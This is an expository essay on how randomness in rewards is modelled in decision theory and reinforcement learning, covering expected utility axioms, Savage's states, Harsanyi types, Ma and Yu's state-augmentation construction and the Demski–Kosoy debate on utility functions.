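# Random rewards as states of the world: fixed utility functions and the inference of preferences

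## Where randomness can enter a model of choice

Decision theory, economics and reinforcement learning all describe an agent by assigning numbers to what it gets. When chance affects what it gets, the modeler has to decide which part of the model the chance belongs to. For example, suppose a player can either pull a lever on a machine or receive 4 coins for certain. Pulling the lever triggers a fair coin toss inside the machine, which pays 10 coins on heads and 0 on tails.

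Two descriptions fit the pull. In the first, the world can turn out in two ways, and the player has a single fixed utility function, which assigns one number to the outcome "10 coins" and another to "0 coins". Only the coin is random. In the second, the pull itself has a random utility, which is 10 half of the time and 0 the other half. Both descriptions average to 5, so the difference hardly matters for the arithmetic of a single pull. It matters when the player can find out about the coin, or when someone else tries to infer the player's preferences from their behaviour.

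### The basic definitions

A preference ordering ranks options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* builds it from one relation, "at least as preferable as", written as ≽. The relation is complete (for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A) and transitive (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C). For a player who likes coins, 10 coins ≽ 4 coins ≽ 0 coins.

A lottery is a list of outcomes o₁, o₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, … that sum to 1. Pulling the lever is the lottery {½: 10 coins, ½: 0 coins}, and declining is the lottery {1: 4 coins}. The expected utility of a lottery L weights the utility of each outcome by its probability:

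EU(L) = Σₖ pₖ u(oₖ)

If u simply counts coins, the pull has expected utility ½·10 + ½·0 = 5, against 4 for declining, so the player pulls.

Utility need not equal the number of coins. Suppose u(0) = 0, u(4) = 6 and u(10) = 10. This function ranks the three payments in the same order as before, but declining now has an expected utility of 6 and pulling has 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a similar example, in which a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Two utility functions agree that staying dry and unencumbered is best and getting wet is worst. Under one, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. Under the other, the values are 4 and 4.4. The sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore affect which option is better, and choices between lotteries can measure them.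 If a player is indifferent between 4 sure coins and a machine that pays 10 with probability 0.6, then u(4) = 6 on the scale where u(0) = 0 and u(10) = 10.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when such a function exists. The preference ordering over lotteries must be complete and transitive, and it must satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, some mixture of A and C is as good as B. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking. An ordering meets all four conditions if and only if some u represents it by expected utility, and u is then unique up to a positive linear transformation, so a·u + b, with a > 0, represents the same ordering. Independence is the contested condition, because many people violate it in well-known examples without seeming irrational.

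Reinforcement learning deals with agents that act again and again. Its usual model is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's classic textbook, set out in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At step t the agent observes a state Sₜ, the condition of the environment at that step, and takes an action Aₜ. One step later it receives a number, the reward Rₜ₊₁, and finds itself in a new state Sₜ₊₁. A single function holds the whole dynamics:

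p(s′, r | s, a) = Pr{Sₜ₊₁ = s′, Rₜ₊₁ = r | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a}

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. If the machine resets every morning to a single state, "ready", and the reward is the number of coins received, then p(ready, 10 | ready, pull) = ½, p(ready, 0 | ready, pull) = ½ and p(ready, 4 | ready, decline) = 1.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state; a player who always pulls has π(pull | ready) = 1. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along one run:

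Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. If three pulls give rewards of 10, 0 and 10, and no rewards follow, the return with γ = 0.9 is 10 + 0 + 8.1 = 18.1. The standard agent maximises the expected return, which is 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 for pulling every morning for ever and 40 for declining every morning.

### Four things that "stochastic utility" can mean

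"Stochastic utility" can refer to at least four things, and arguments about it easily go wrong when two people mean different things by it. It helps to imagine an observer who watches the player for a hundred mornings and records only "pull" or "decline".

A *random reward* is drawn after the player acts, R ~ p(r | s, a), so nobody knows it when the player chooses. A player whose utility is the number of coins compares an expected 5 with 4 and pulls, and does the same every morning regardless of the previous day's coin flip. The observer therefore records a hundred pulls, even though the payments vary.

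A *random utility*, as economists use the term, comes from a draw before the choice. Write θ for the player's taste on a given morning, μ for the distribution that θ comes from, and u(o; θ) for the utility of outcome o under that taste. The player knows θ and maximises expected utility given it. The observer does not know θ, and so (leaving ties aside) can only predict frequencies:

Pr(a) = μ{θ : a has the highest expected utility under u(·; θ)}

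Suppose the player wakes up bold on half of mornings, with u(4; bold) = 4, and cautious on the other half, with u(4; cautious) = 6, while 0 and 10 coins keep the utilities 0 and 10. The bold player pulls and the cautious player declines. The observer counts about fifty pulls in a hundred choices, and every choice was the best one given the player's utilities that morning. The coin inside the machine is still random, but it doesn't explain why the behaviour varies.

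*Uncertainty about a fixed utility* places the randomness in an observer's beliefs. The player has one function u, the same every morning, and the observer holds a probability distribution b(u) over what it might be. An observer who gives even odds to u(4) = 4 and u(4) = 6 predicts a pull on the first morning with probability ½, as the random utility model did. From the second morning on, the predictions differ. After one pull the observer has ruled out u(4) = 6 and expects a pull every time. Because u is fixed, there will be either a hundred pulls or none. Inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward function from behaviour, starts from this kind of uncertainty. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes its classical problem as identifying which reward function a demonstrator is optimising, often only up to a class of equivalent ones.

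The agent may also be uncertain about their own utility function. If the machine pays in a sweet that the player has never tasted, the player may not know what 10 of them are worth. A natural procedure is to average over the candidate utility functions and maximise Σᵤ b(u) EUᵤ(a). That average requires all the candidates to be on one scale, which preference orderings alone do not supply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, utilities in this tradition cannot be compared between two people because each person's function has its own arbitrary zero and unit. Two candidate functions for the same person seem to have the same problem.

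With a *choice error*, the utility function is fixed and the player knows it, but does not always act on it. In the simplest version, the player takes the worse option with probability ε. (Under the more common logit rule, the player makes an error less often when it would lose more utility.) With ε = 0.1 and a utility that counts coins, the observer sees about ninety pulls and ten refusals. The refusals are slips, so they are not evidence that the player sometimes prefers 4 sure coins. But a player who never slips, and whose taste favors pulling on nine mornings out of ten, would produce the same record.

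All four can occur together. The player's mood may vary, their hand may slip, the observer may not know them, and the machine may toss a coin.

### Two uses of the word "state"

A good deal of the disagreement about where to put the draw is a clash of vocabulary. Leonard Savage, whose *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave decision theory its best-known account of choice under uncertainty, used "state" for a feature of the world that the agent does not control and is uncertain about. What the agent cares about he called a consequence; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that "outcome" is a later substitute for his word. An act is then a function f from states to consequences. For the machine:

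| | Coin would land heads | Coin would land tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pull | 10 coins | 0 coins |
| Decline | 4 coins | 4 coins |

The columns are Savage's states and the cells are his consequences. Each column has a probability and each cell has a utility, so the expected utility of an act f is U(f) = Σᵢ P(sᵢ) u(f(sᵢ)). His axiom of state neutrality separates probability from utility by requiring that learning which column is actual does not change the ranking of the consequences.

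A state in reinforcement learning is nearly the opposite in each of these respects. In a Markov decision process, the agent sees the state before it acts, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) emphasises, and its actions help determine the next state. The state can also carry value, because a reward function may depend on the state.

In reinforcement learning, to "put the draw in the state" means to replace the next state "ready" with "ready, last toss heads" or "ready, last toss tails", and to make the reward a fixed function of that richer state. This is state augmentation, and a theorem covers the general case. In Savage's terms, it puts the draw in the consequence. A follower of Savage who took the phrase literally would find the proposal either redundant, because the coin's face is already a state in Savage's sense, or illegitimate, because attaching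 utility directly to it would break state neutrality.

The translation matters most when the payment looks the same whatever the outcome of the draw. For example, a second machine might always pay out an umbrella, which is worth 10 to the player if it rains that day and 0 if it stays dry. The umbrella's utility appears random if the consequence is just "an umbrella". If "an umbrella on a wet day" and "an umbrella on a dry day" are separate consequences, a fixed utility function assigns a value to each, and the weather is again a state in Savage's sense.

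*States of nature and the nature of states* (Karni 2017), an economist's reworking of Savage, builds this discipline into its definitions. It starts with the available actions and their feasible consequences, and defines a state as a complete assignment of one consequence to each action. The lever machine then has two states, "pull gives 10, decline gives 4" and "pull gives 0, decline gives 4". Neither state includes the coin itself, so a draw can matter only through a consequence. If the machine used a die and paid 10 on any even number, there would still be only two states, because faces with the same consequences for every action count as the same state.

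Karni also applies the construction to David Kreps's "subjective states", which Kreps derived from people's preferences over menus, in particular from their wish to keep options open. If choices satisfy a consistency condition, each state in Karni's version corresponds to a complete and transitive preference ordering. The bold and the cautious morning are states in roughly this sense, so the word "state" can refer to a fact about the player as well as a fact about the coin.

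Another mismatch is that Savage's table has an entry for how the coin would land even on mornings when the player declines and nobody tosses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this with a similar gamble, which wins $100 on heads and loses $100 on tails. If the gambler refuses and the coin is never tossed, there may be no fact about how it would have landed. David Lewis, Brian Skyrms and Jordan Howard Sobel responded by letting an act and a state together fix only a probability for each outcome. Their framework looks much like p(s′, r | s, a), where the chance comes after the action and the coin's result need not be settled beforehand.

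### A fixed utility with a varying reward

The reward for a given state and action can vary even when the utility of each outcome is fixed. In the machine example, the utility of 10 coins never changes, but the pair (ready, pull) yields 10 on some mornings and 0 on others, because "ready" and "pull" do not fully describe what happens.

The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has a richer case, a robot that collects empty soda cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. Each can counts 1, and a rescue after the battery runs flat counts −3. That valuation is as fixed as one could wish. But the number of cans the robot finds while searching varies, so the table that describes the problem lists only the expected number for each transition. In general the expected reward for a state and action is

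r(s, a) = Σᵣ r Σₛ′ p(s′, r | s, a)

which for pulling the lever is 5, a payment that the machine never makes. Some treatments adopt the average from the start: *Planning with Uncertainty* defines the reward function R(s, a, s′) as the expected immediate reward. A "deterministic reward function" can therefore mean that the reward itself never varies given its arguments, which is what Abel and colleagues assume in their study of expressivity, or merely that its average is a definite number, which is true of the lever machine as well.

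The reward can even vary without any chance. Suppose the player cares about the total number of coins won, with u(10) = 10 and u(20) = 16. The first win adds 10 to the player's utility and the second adds 6. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, write the reward for a step t that follows a history h as the change it makes:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

where h·t is the history with the step added at the end. Any utility over histories yields a reward in this way, but the reward depends on the whole past. Someone who records only "ready, pull, 10 coins" will find 10 on one occasion and 6 on another, and may well put the difference down to noise.

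Bowling and colleagues also show when this dependence on the past disappears. They take preferences over probability distributions of histories, keep the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and add a fifth, which requires that placing the same step in front of two histories scale the gap between them by a factor that depends only on that step. Preferences meet all five conditions exactly when a discount and a deterministic reward represent them, with the reward depending only on the latest observation and action. The environment can still have any degree of randomness. The agent observes the coins in the tray, and the reward is a fixed function of that observation, so it is uncertain only until the toss.

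### Where the positions part

How to model a random draw depends on whether the agent can see it and whether the agent can change it. Savage's own example is a cook with a sixth egg that may be rotten. If the cook throws the egg away unopened, Savage lists two consequences, since a good egg may have gone to waste, but Karni lists only one, because nobody can perceive the difference. Bowling and colleagues make a related distinction between rewards that the agent can compute from its own observations and rewards that a designer, who may see more, has to supply. Savage's states are by definition outside the agent's control, and Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because the agent must not be able to alter it at will. If a player learns to tilt the machine so that heads comes up more often, the odds depend on the player's act, and a table with one fixed probability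 for each column no longer describes the choice.

A record of ninety pulls in a hundred mornings fits both a player who errs one time in ten and a player whose taste changes one morning in ten. The two models are observationally equivalent for this kind of data, meaning that they predict the same data. Other kinds of data, such as choices at other odds or with a third option, could distinguish them, depending on what each model assumes about errors and tastes.

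Suppose the player has one fixed utility function and never slips, and an observer knows this. From a hundred pulls, the observer can infer only that u(4) is at most 5, on the scale where u(0) = 0 and u(10) = 10. Even unlimited data of this kind would not narrow the range further, so the value of u(4) is not identified. The observer could find it exactly by varying the odds of the coin until the player was indifferent.

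## The case for a fixed utility over states that record the draw

The first step of the case is almost a matter of notation. Write x for what the player does and w for the draw. A random utility gives each x a number that depends on w, so pulling the lever has utility 10 if w is heads and 0 if w is tails. But a rule that yields one number for each x and each w is an ordinary function of two arguments:

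U(pull, heads) = 10, U(pull, tails) = 0, U(decline, heads) = U(decline, tails) = 4

All the randomness is in the distribution of w, and none of it is in this list. The expected utility of an action, Σ P(w) U(x, w), is still 5 for pulling and 4 for declining.

The step also works when a model has no coin and specifies only a distribution of rewards, p(r | s, a). Let w be a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and let the reward be the smallest r for which the probability of getting r or less is at least w. For the lever, any w up to ½ gives 0 and any larger w gives 10. We can rewrite every reward distribution this way, including continuous ones, so the rewriting alone is no evidence about what the agent cares about.

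Control theory often adopts this arrangement as a convention. *Connecting Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes the next state as s′ = h(s, a, ξ), where ξ is a random disturbance, and takes the reward function to be deterministic, while allowing that some environments may call for a probabilistic one. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an Alignment Forum post about agents with a boundary between themselves and their environment, similarly starts from a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives an observation that may reveal only part of the state, and removes the reward function. Chance can then enter in the next state, in the observation, and in the way the observation changes the agent's internal state. Utility is a fixed function of these things and of time. To recover the original problem, the post sets U(e, a, t) = R′(e,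 a)γᵗ, where e is the environment's state. But R′ is deterministic from the start, and the post never discusses rewards that vary for the same e and a, so it illustrates the convention without arguing against random rewards.

### Whether the player cares about the draw, and when it happens

The notation leaves two questions open. One is whether w belongs among the things the player has preferences over. The weather does if the machine pays in umbrellas. But suppose the machine pays in coins, and a coin counter reports 9 or 11 when the tray holds 10. The reported reward is random, and a modeler can write it as a function of the coins and the error, but the player wants coins and is indifferent to the error. Mood is a harder case. A modeler can easily write down U(4 coins, bold) and U(4 coins, cautious), but it is less clear that the player has any preference between receiving 4 coins in one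 mood and receiving them in the other.

The other question is whether the draw comes before or after the choice. If the player must choose before the toss, the best they can do is

maxₓ Σ P(w) U(x, w) = max(5, 4) = 5

If the player sees the coin first, they pull on heads and decline on tails, and the average becomes

Σ P(w) maxₓ U(x, w) = ½·10 + ½·4 = 7

The function U is the same in both cases, but an observer would record a hundred pulls in a hundred mornings in the first and about fifty in the second. A modeler who rewrites a random utility as a function on pairs therefore still has to specify who learns w and when.

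John Harsanyi used the same device in a three-part article, published in 1967 and 1968, on games in which the players do not know each other's payoffs. Analyzing such games seemed to require an endless hierarchy of beliefs about payoffs, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. Harsanyi gave each player a "type", which summarizes everything that the player privately knows, including their own payoffs. The game then begins with a move by nature, a lottery that draws the types, and each player learns only their own. Every payoff is a fixed function of the actions and the types. Harsanyi thereby turned ignorance of the rules into ignorance of an earlier chance move, which game theorists could already analyze.

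For example, suppose a seller offers the lever machine, which is worth nothing to the seller, to a buyer who values it at either 10 or 4 coins. In Harsanyi's version, nature picks the valuation, say with even odds, and only the buyer learns it. The buyer's payoff from a purchase is the valuation minus the price. If the seller asks for 4, the buyer always accepts (assuming that an indifferent buyer buys), and the seller gets 4. If the seller asks for 10, the buyer accepts only if the valuation is 10, and the seller gets 5 on average. So the seller asks for 10, and would switch to 4 if the probability of the high valuation fell below 0.4.

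In this example, as with a random utility, the draw comes before the buyer's choice, and the buyer knows it while the seller does not. If we double all the payoffs of the high type and leave those of the low type alone, the buyer and the seller behave as before, because each type of buyer compares only its own options. Harsanyi's analysis requires a fixed payoff function on pairs of actions and types, but it doesn't require the buyer to prefer being one type to the other. It does require the players to agree on the odds of nature's lottery, an assumption that is doubtful in many applications.

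### One ordering over lotteries gives one utility function

A better argument for a fixed utility comes from how the proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem constructs the function. The best outcome, 10 coins, is assigned utility 1, and the worst, 0 coins, is assigned utility 0. For any outcome in between, the continuity axiom guarantees a probability p at which the player is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The outcome's utility is defined as p. For example, if a player is indifferent between 4 coins and the lottery with p = 0.6, then u(4) = 0.6.

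By independence, we can then replace 4 coins with that lottery wherever they appear. For instance, a lottery with even chances of 4 coins and 0 coins is as good as a 0.3 chance of 10 coins. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome, which is its expected utility, and the player prefers the larger chance. We chose freely only the utilities of the best and worst outcomes, so the ordering determines u up to scale and origin.

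If the outcomes are pairs (x, w) and the player's ranking of all lotteries over them meets the four conditions, the theorem gives a single fixed U. Suppose we also describe the player's utility as varying at random between two functions, u and v. If both represent the player's ordering, then v = a·u + b with a > 0, and the variation makes no difference to any choice. If v is not a rescaling of u, the two functions rank some pair of lotteries differently. The bold and cautious functions from the lever example, with u(4) = 0.4 and u(4) = 0.6 on the present scale, differ on whether to pull at even odds, so the player has one ordering when bold and another when cautious.

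So a random utility that affects behavior implies either more than one ordering or a description of the outcomes that left something out. I think this is the best argument for the fixed function, but it depends on a premise. The theorem assumes completeness, and completeness over pairs asks for more than completeness over coins. The player must be able to rank "4 coins while bold" against "10 coins while cautious", and must rank lotteries that mix the two. For weather and umbrellas this seems reasonable. For moods, a defender of the fixed function has to argue for it, since choices within each mood do not reveal the comparison. (Savage and Robert Aumann corresponded about a related difficulty, that of utilities that depend on the state.)

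For reinforcement learning, the fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues turns a utility over whole histories into a reward for each step. With all five axioms, the utility of a history that begins with step t and continues with h satisfies

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t consists of an observation and an action, and the discount γ(t) may differ from step to step.

The axioms also determine the reward more precisely than the original theorem determines a utility function. A utility function has an arbitrary scale and origin, but r is unique up to scale, because the empty history has utility 0. Adding a constant to every reward would make no difference in a single choice, but it changes the goal in a sequence of steps because it can reverse preferences between histories of different lengths. For example, with no discounting, one step worth 5 is better than two steps worth 2 each. If we add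 2 to the reward for every step, the totals become 7 and 8, and the preference reverses.

### Averaging before or after the utility

A fixed utility over draws also requires averaging the utilities of the draws rather than the coins. Suppose the player's utility for c coins is √c. Declining has utility √4 = 2, and pulling has expected utility ½·√10 + ½·√0 ≈ 1.58, so the player declines. If a modeler first replaces the machine's random payment with its average, 5 coins, pulling appears to have utility √5 ≈ 2.24, and the model wrongly predicts a pull.

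| | Decline | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the utilities | 2 | 1.58 |
| Utility of the average | 2 | 2.24 |

The bottom row describes a machine that always pays 5 coins, which the player was never offered. With u(c) = c the two rows would agree, so the simplification is harmless for an agent that maximizes the expected number of coins.

The same problem arises with other ways of combining rewards. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) contrasts the expectation of aggregated rewards with the aggregate of expected rewards, using the maximum as its example. If the player pulls twice and cares only about the larger payment, they get 10 unless both tosses come up tails, so the expected maximum is ¾·10 = 7.5. If we average each payment first, both are 5, so the maximum is 5. A later step cannot undo the averaging because, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in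 Reward Learning* (2022) points out, different reward distributions can have the same mean.

### Ma and Yu's construction

Many reinforcement learning methods accept only a deterministic reward that depends on the current state and action. Random rewards are usually replaced by their average to meet this requirement. In *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ma and Yu (2018) prove that an alternative preserves the distribution of returns. They start from a process with finite sets of states, actions and possible rewards J. Action a in state x leads to state y with probability p(y | x, a), and this transition yields reward j in J with probability d(j | x, a, y). They build a second process as follows.

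1. *New states.* For each combination of x, a, y and j there is a state (x, a, y, j). It records that the agent was in x, took action a, arrived in y and drew the reward j.
2. *Reward.* The state (x, a, y, j) always pays j.
3. *Transitions.* From (x, a, y, j), action a′ leads to (y, a′, y′, j′) with probability p(y′ | y, a′)·d(j′ | y, a′, y′). The environment is really in y, so only y and the new action affect what comes next.
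4. *Starting states.* At the start there is no previous step to record. Ma and Yu add one blank state nₓ for each original state x. It pays 0, has the same starting probability as x, and has the transitions that x would have.
5. *Delay.* The first real reward now arrives one step late, because the agent must enter a state before the state can pay. Dividing every reward by γ corrects this.

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and the first pull wins 10 coins. In the original process, this contributes 10 to the return. In the new process, the blank state comes first and gives 0, so the 10 is discounted to 9. With the correction, the state that records the win gives 10/0.9 ≈ 11.1, which again contributes 10.

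The lever machine has one state, two actions and three possible rewards, so the recipe yields 1·2·1·3 = 6 recording states and one blank state. Only three of the six can occur: pulled and won 10, pulled and won 0, and declined and received 4. The toss still happens after the pull, but it is now a random move to one of two states, each with a fixed reward.

The proof matches the two processes run by run. A run of the original process that goes through x₁, a₁, j₁, x₂, a₂, j₂, x₃ corresponds to exactly one run of the new process, which goes from the blank state for x₁ to (x₁, a₁, x₂, j₁) and then to (x₂, a₂, x₃, j₂). For any policy π in the original process, let the agent in (x, a, y, j) act just as π would act in y. The first step then has the same probability in both processes:

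μ(x₁)·π(a₁ | x₁)·p(x₂ | x₁, a₁)·d(j₁ | x₁, a₁, x₂)

where μ is the starting distribution. Each further step multiplies both probabilities by the same factors for the action, the next state and the reward. By induction, matching runs of any length have equal probability. They also have the same rewards, apart from the initial 0 and the division by γ, so the returns have the same distribution.

Recording the draw enlarges the state space. With 3 states, 3 actions and 4 reward values, there are 3²·3·4 = 108 recording states and 3 blank states, for a total of 111. Most of the record is unnecessary, however. The reward depends only on j, and the next transition depends only on y and the new action, so we can drop x and a. Recording just the pair (y, j) requires 3·4 + 3 = 15 states. Ma and Yu (2019), in *Variance-Based Risk Estimations in Markov Processes via Transformation with State Lumping*,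 prove that such a merger preserves the rewards when the policy is fixed. The same reasoning applies when the actions are left open, provided that the policy doesn't use the discarded x and a.

Ma and Yu list two drawbacks, the size of the new state space and the loss of recurrence. Some methods need recurrence, which means that the process keeps returning to each of its states, but here no transition leads back to a blank state. Ma and Yu also leave open how to treat rewards with a continuous distribution, for which the construction would need infinitely many states.

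The record must also hold a separate draw for each visit, not just one for each state. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) shows why with an example. Its method calculates returns from the discounted time that a run spends in each state, assuming that each state's reward never varies. One run visits x₁ once and then x₂ twice, while another visits x₂ once and then x₁ twice. If γ ≈ 0.618, so that γ + γ² = 1, the two runs spend equal discounted time in each state, and any fixed rewards give them equal returns. Suppose instead that each visit to x₁ gives a new reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other states give no reward. The first run's return then has variance γ² ≈ 0.38 and the second's has γ⁴ + γ⁶ ≈ 0.20. The discounted time spent in x₁ no longer determines the distribution of the return, because the second run makes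 two separate draws there.

### What averaging does to a stock of goods

Ma and Yu test their construction on a small inventory problem. A warehouse holds at most 2 units of a product. In each period, customers want 0, 1 or 2 units with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A sale brings in 8. An order costs 4 plus 2 per unit, and storing a unit costs 1 per period. The policy under study always orders enough to fill the warehouse.

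When the warehouse is empty, the order costs 8 and sales bring in 0, 8 or 16, so the reward is −8, 0 or 8. The average is 0, and the simplified model assigns 0 to every such period. The reward here is a fixed function of the stock before the order, the order, and the stock afterwards. It looks random only if one leaves out the next state, so the simplified model is averaging over next states, and there is no separate random payment.

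With γ = 0.95, Ma and Yu estimated the distribution of returns from the averaged rewards and from the transformed process, and compared both estimates with simulations. They measured error as the largest gap between the estimated and simulated cumulative distributions, which was 0.145 for the averaged rewards and 0.012 for the transformed process. This means that for some level of return, the averaged model's probability of falling below that level was off by 14.5 percentage points. The averaged distribution was too narrow because averaging removes the variation between periods that start with the same stock and order.

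Ma and Yu then considered an agent that wants the best possible chance of exceeding a given return, a form of the risk measure known as value-at-risk. Comparing all the deterministic policies, they found that averaging the rewards could change the estimate of that best chance by about 0.150. The figures shouldn't be read as typical, because they come from one toy problem and both estimates assume that returns are roughly normal. Averaging can make the predicted distribution of returns too narrow, because it removes variation within a step, or too wide, because it breaks any link between the reward and the next state. Suppose a step is equally likely to give a reward of 1 and lead to a future worth −1 (after discounting), or to give a reward of −1 and lead to a future worth 1. The return is always 0, but the averaged model gives a reward of 0 for the step and so predicts returns of −1 and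 1. Ma and Yu point out that the simplification works perfectly for an agent that cares only about the expected return.

Their second paper repeats the comparison for a process with two states and two actions, using two other risk measures. One is the mean return minus a multiple of its standard deviation. The estimate from the transformed process stayed close to the simulated value, unlike the estimate from averaged rewards. The other is an exponential utility, β⁻¹ log E[exp(βG)], where G is the return and a negative β means aversion to risk. Ma and Yu approximate it by the mean plus β/2 times the variance. This approximation worked for β between −0.1 and 0.1 but was very inaccurate over the range from −3 to 3, even with the transformed process. Recording the draw preserves the distribution of returns, but a formula that uses only the mean and variance can still be inaccurate.

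### Acting on the recorded draw

A state that records the draw also lets the agent respond to it. Bowling and colleagues describe a variance-averse agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses between an action that gives 0 and one that gives 1. Suppose its goal is to maximize the mean of the total reward minus three times the variance. If it always chooses 1, the total is 1 or 2 with equal probability, which scores 1.5 − 3·0.25 = 0.75. If it chooses the opposite of what it first received, the total is always 1, which scores 1. The agent can follow this better policy only if its state includes the first reward. Bowling and colleagues trace the difficulty to their fifth axiom and note that enlarging the state overcomes it.

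For longer runs, a state that records only the last draw is not enough. If a player's utility is the square root of all the coins won, the first 10 coins add 3.16 and the next 10 add only 1.31, so the value of another win depends on the running total. Ma and Yu's state doesn't include that total. Their theorem that every policy of the original process keeps its distribution of returns still holds, but a player who wants to choose the best policy for this utility may need a state that includes the total.

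*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) describes a practical drawback of including the running total of rewards in the state. To know which state it is in, the agent must keep receiving rewards after training ends or have a model that predicts them.

The case for recording the draw assumes that the outcome of each run matters. The same paper discusses a case in which recording the draw would be wrong. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent receives several kinds of reward, and a utility function combines them. The goal can be to maximize either the average utility of the returns from each run or the utility of the average return. For the second goal, Vamplew and colleagues argued in earlier work that the state should accumulate the *expected* reward of each transition so far, not the actual reward. This makes sense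 for someone who runs a thousand lever machines and cares about the average payment per machine. The square-root player, who receives only what one machine pays, needs the actual draws.

### How complete the record has to be

So far, an outcome has been a full description of everything the agent cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets up expected utility theory similarly, defining states, acts and outcomes as subsets of one maximal set of possibilities. Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, objects to a strong form of this picture, in which a rational agent has a computable utility function over complete physical configurations of the universe. Demski argues that agents have beliefs and preferences about things they can think about, and that they can't think about a complete world.

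Demski's alternative is a theory by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent assigns a probability and a value directly to events. The values must be consistent when an event splits into parts. For the lever machine, this requires

V(pull) = ½·V(pull and heads) + ½·V(pull and tails)

which is the familiar 5 = ½·10 + ½·0. But the equation no longer defines the left side by means of the right. The agent can start with a value for "pull", and can split "pull and heads" further if more detail matters. The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms assume that this splitting never ends, so there are no complete worlds for a utility function to take as its arguments.

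Demski's main example is a button that the agent may press on any day. Pressing it at some point is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. This utility is not computable as a function of the whole history, because a program given a history without a press would have to keep reading forever. An agent that assigns values to events needs only a probability that it will eventually press the button, which it can lower after each day without a press.

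Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the theory of agents, disagreed in the comments. She accepted that an agent should not have to define its preferences in terms of fundamental physics, but argued that this is no reason to give up utility functions. The function can be written in terms of the things the agent cares about, and physics can be added later as a more detailed account of how those things behave. In the lever example, the function refers to coins, and a player who learns about atoms can keep the same function.

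Kosoy was also unconvinced by the button example. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button gets pressed on day n if and only if the program halts after n steps. An algorithm can compute the probability of any finite stretch of days, but no algorithm can compute the probability that the button is ever pressed, because that equals the probability that a random program halts. So moving from worlds to events does not guarantee that the agent can calculate the values it needs. Kosoy added that utilities of this kind may leave the agent without a best policy. For example, if each day of waiting brought a small bonus, waiting one more day would always be better than pressing now, but waiting for ever would be the worst option.

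Demski replied that he did not want to rule out preferences that people might have. He said one could ask for a bound on the agent's losses where no best policy exists. He also argued that people's descriptions of the world always leave room for new facts. In a later comment he conceded that the post had combined separate points about beliefs, utilities and computability into a "false dichotomy".

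The proposal to record the draw holds up fairly well against this objection, because it only requires a description detailed enough for the choice at hand, not a complete world. This is close to what Savage called a "small world". The description can still be too coarse. Suppose the player learns that half of the machine's winning payouts are worthless counterfeits. "Pull and heads" is then a gamble with an expected value of 5 rather than a final outcome, so pulling is worth 2.5 and the player should take the 4 coins. A follower of Jeffrey would split the event and a defender of the fixed function would add "genuine" or "counterfeit" to the state, but both would get the same number.

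## The case for random rewards in reinforcement learning

The construction in Ma and Yu's theorem preserves the whole distribution of returns but requires a larger state space. Much of reinforcement learning aims only to maximize expected return. A modeler with that goal can leave the reward random, plan with its average, and do without the extra states.

### Replacing a random reward with its mean

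Suppose the agent knows the transition probabilities and the reward distributions. Write r(s, a) for the mean reward after action a in state s. For any policy,

E[Σₜ γᵗ Rₜ₊₁] = Σₜ γᵗ E[Rₜ₊₁]

= Σₜ γᵗ E[ E[Rₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ] ]

= Σₜ γᵗ E[ r(Sₜ, Aₜ) ]

The first line holds because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even if the rewards are correlated with one another or with the next state. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, this extends to infinitely many steps. The second line averages the reward first within each combination of state and action, then across combinations. The third line is the expected return in a simplified process where the reward is always r(s, a). Both processes have the same transition probabilities, so a policy visits each state with the same frequency in both. Every policy therefore has the same expected return in both processes, and so the best policy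 is also the same.

A policy in the original process could also depend on past payments, which the agent no longer sees in the simplified process, but this gives no advantage. Once the agent knows the current state, past payments carry no information about what comes next, so it could only use them to randomize its actions. It doesn't need to randomize, because an optimal policy can pick one action in each state, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

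The best achievable expected return from state s, written V(s), satisfies Bellman's equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

The value function V depends on the random rewards only through their means. In Ma and Yu's process, a state that records arriving in y with a reward of j has the value j/γ + V(y). The agent's next action cannot affect j/γ, so the best next action depends only on y. For the lever machine with γ = 0.9, the state "won 10" is worth 10/0.9 + 50 ≈ 61.1 and the state "won 0" is worth 50, and the player should pull the lever in both states.

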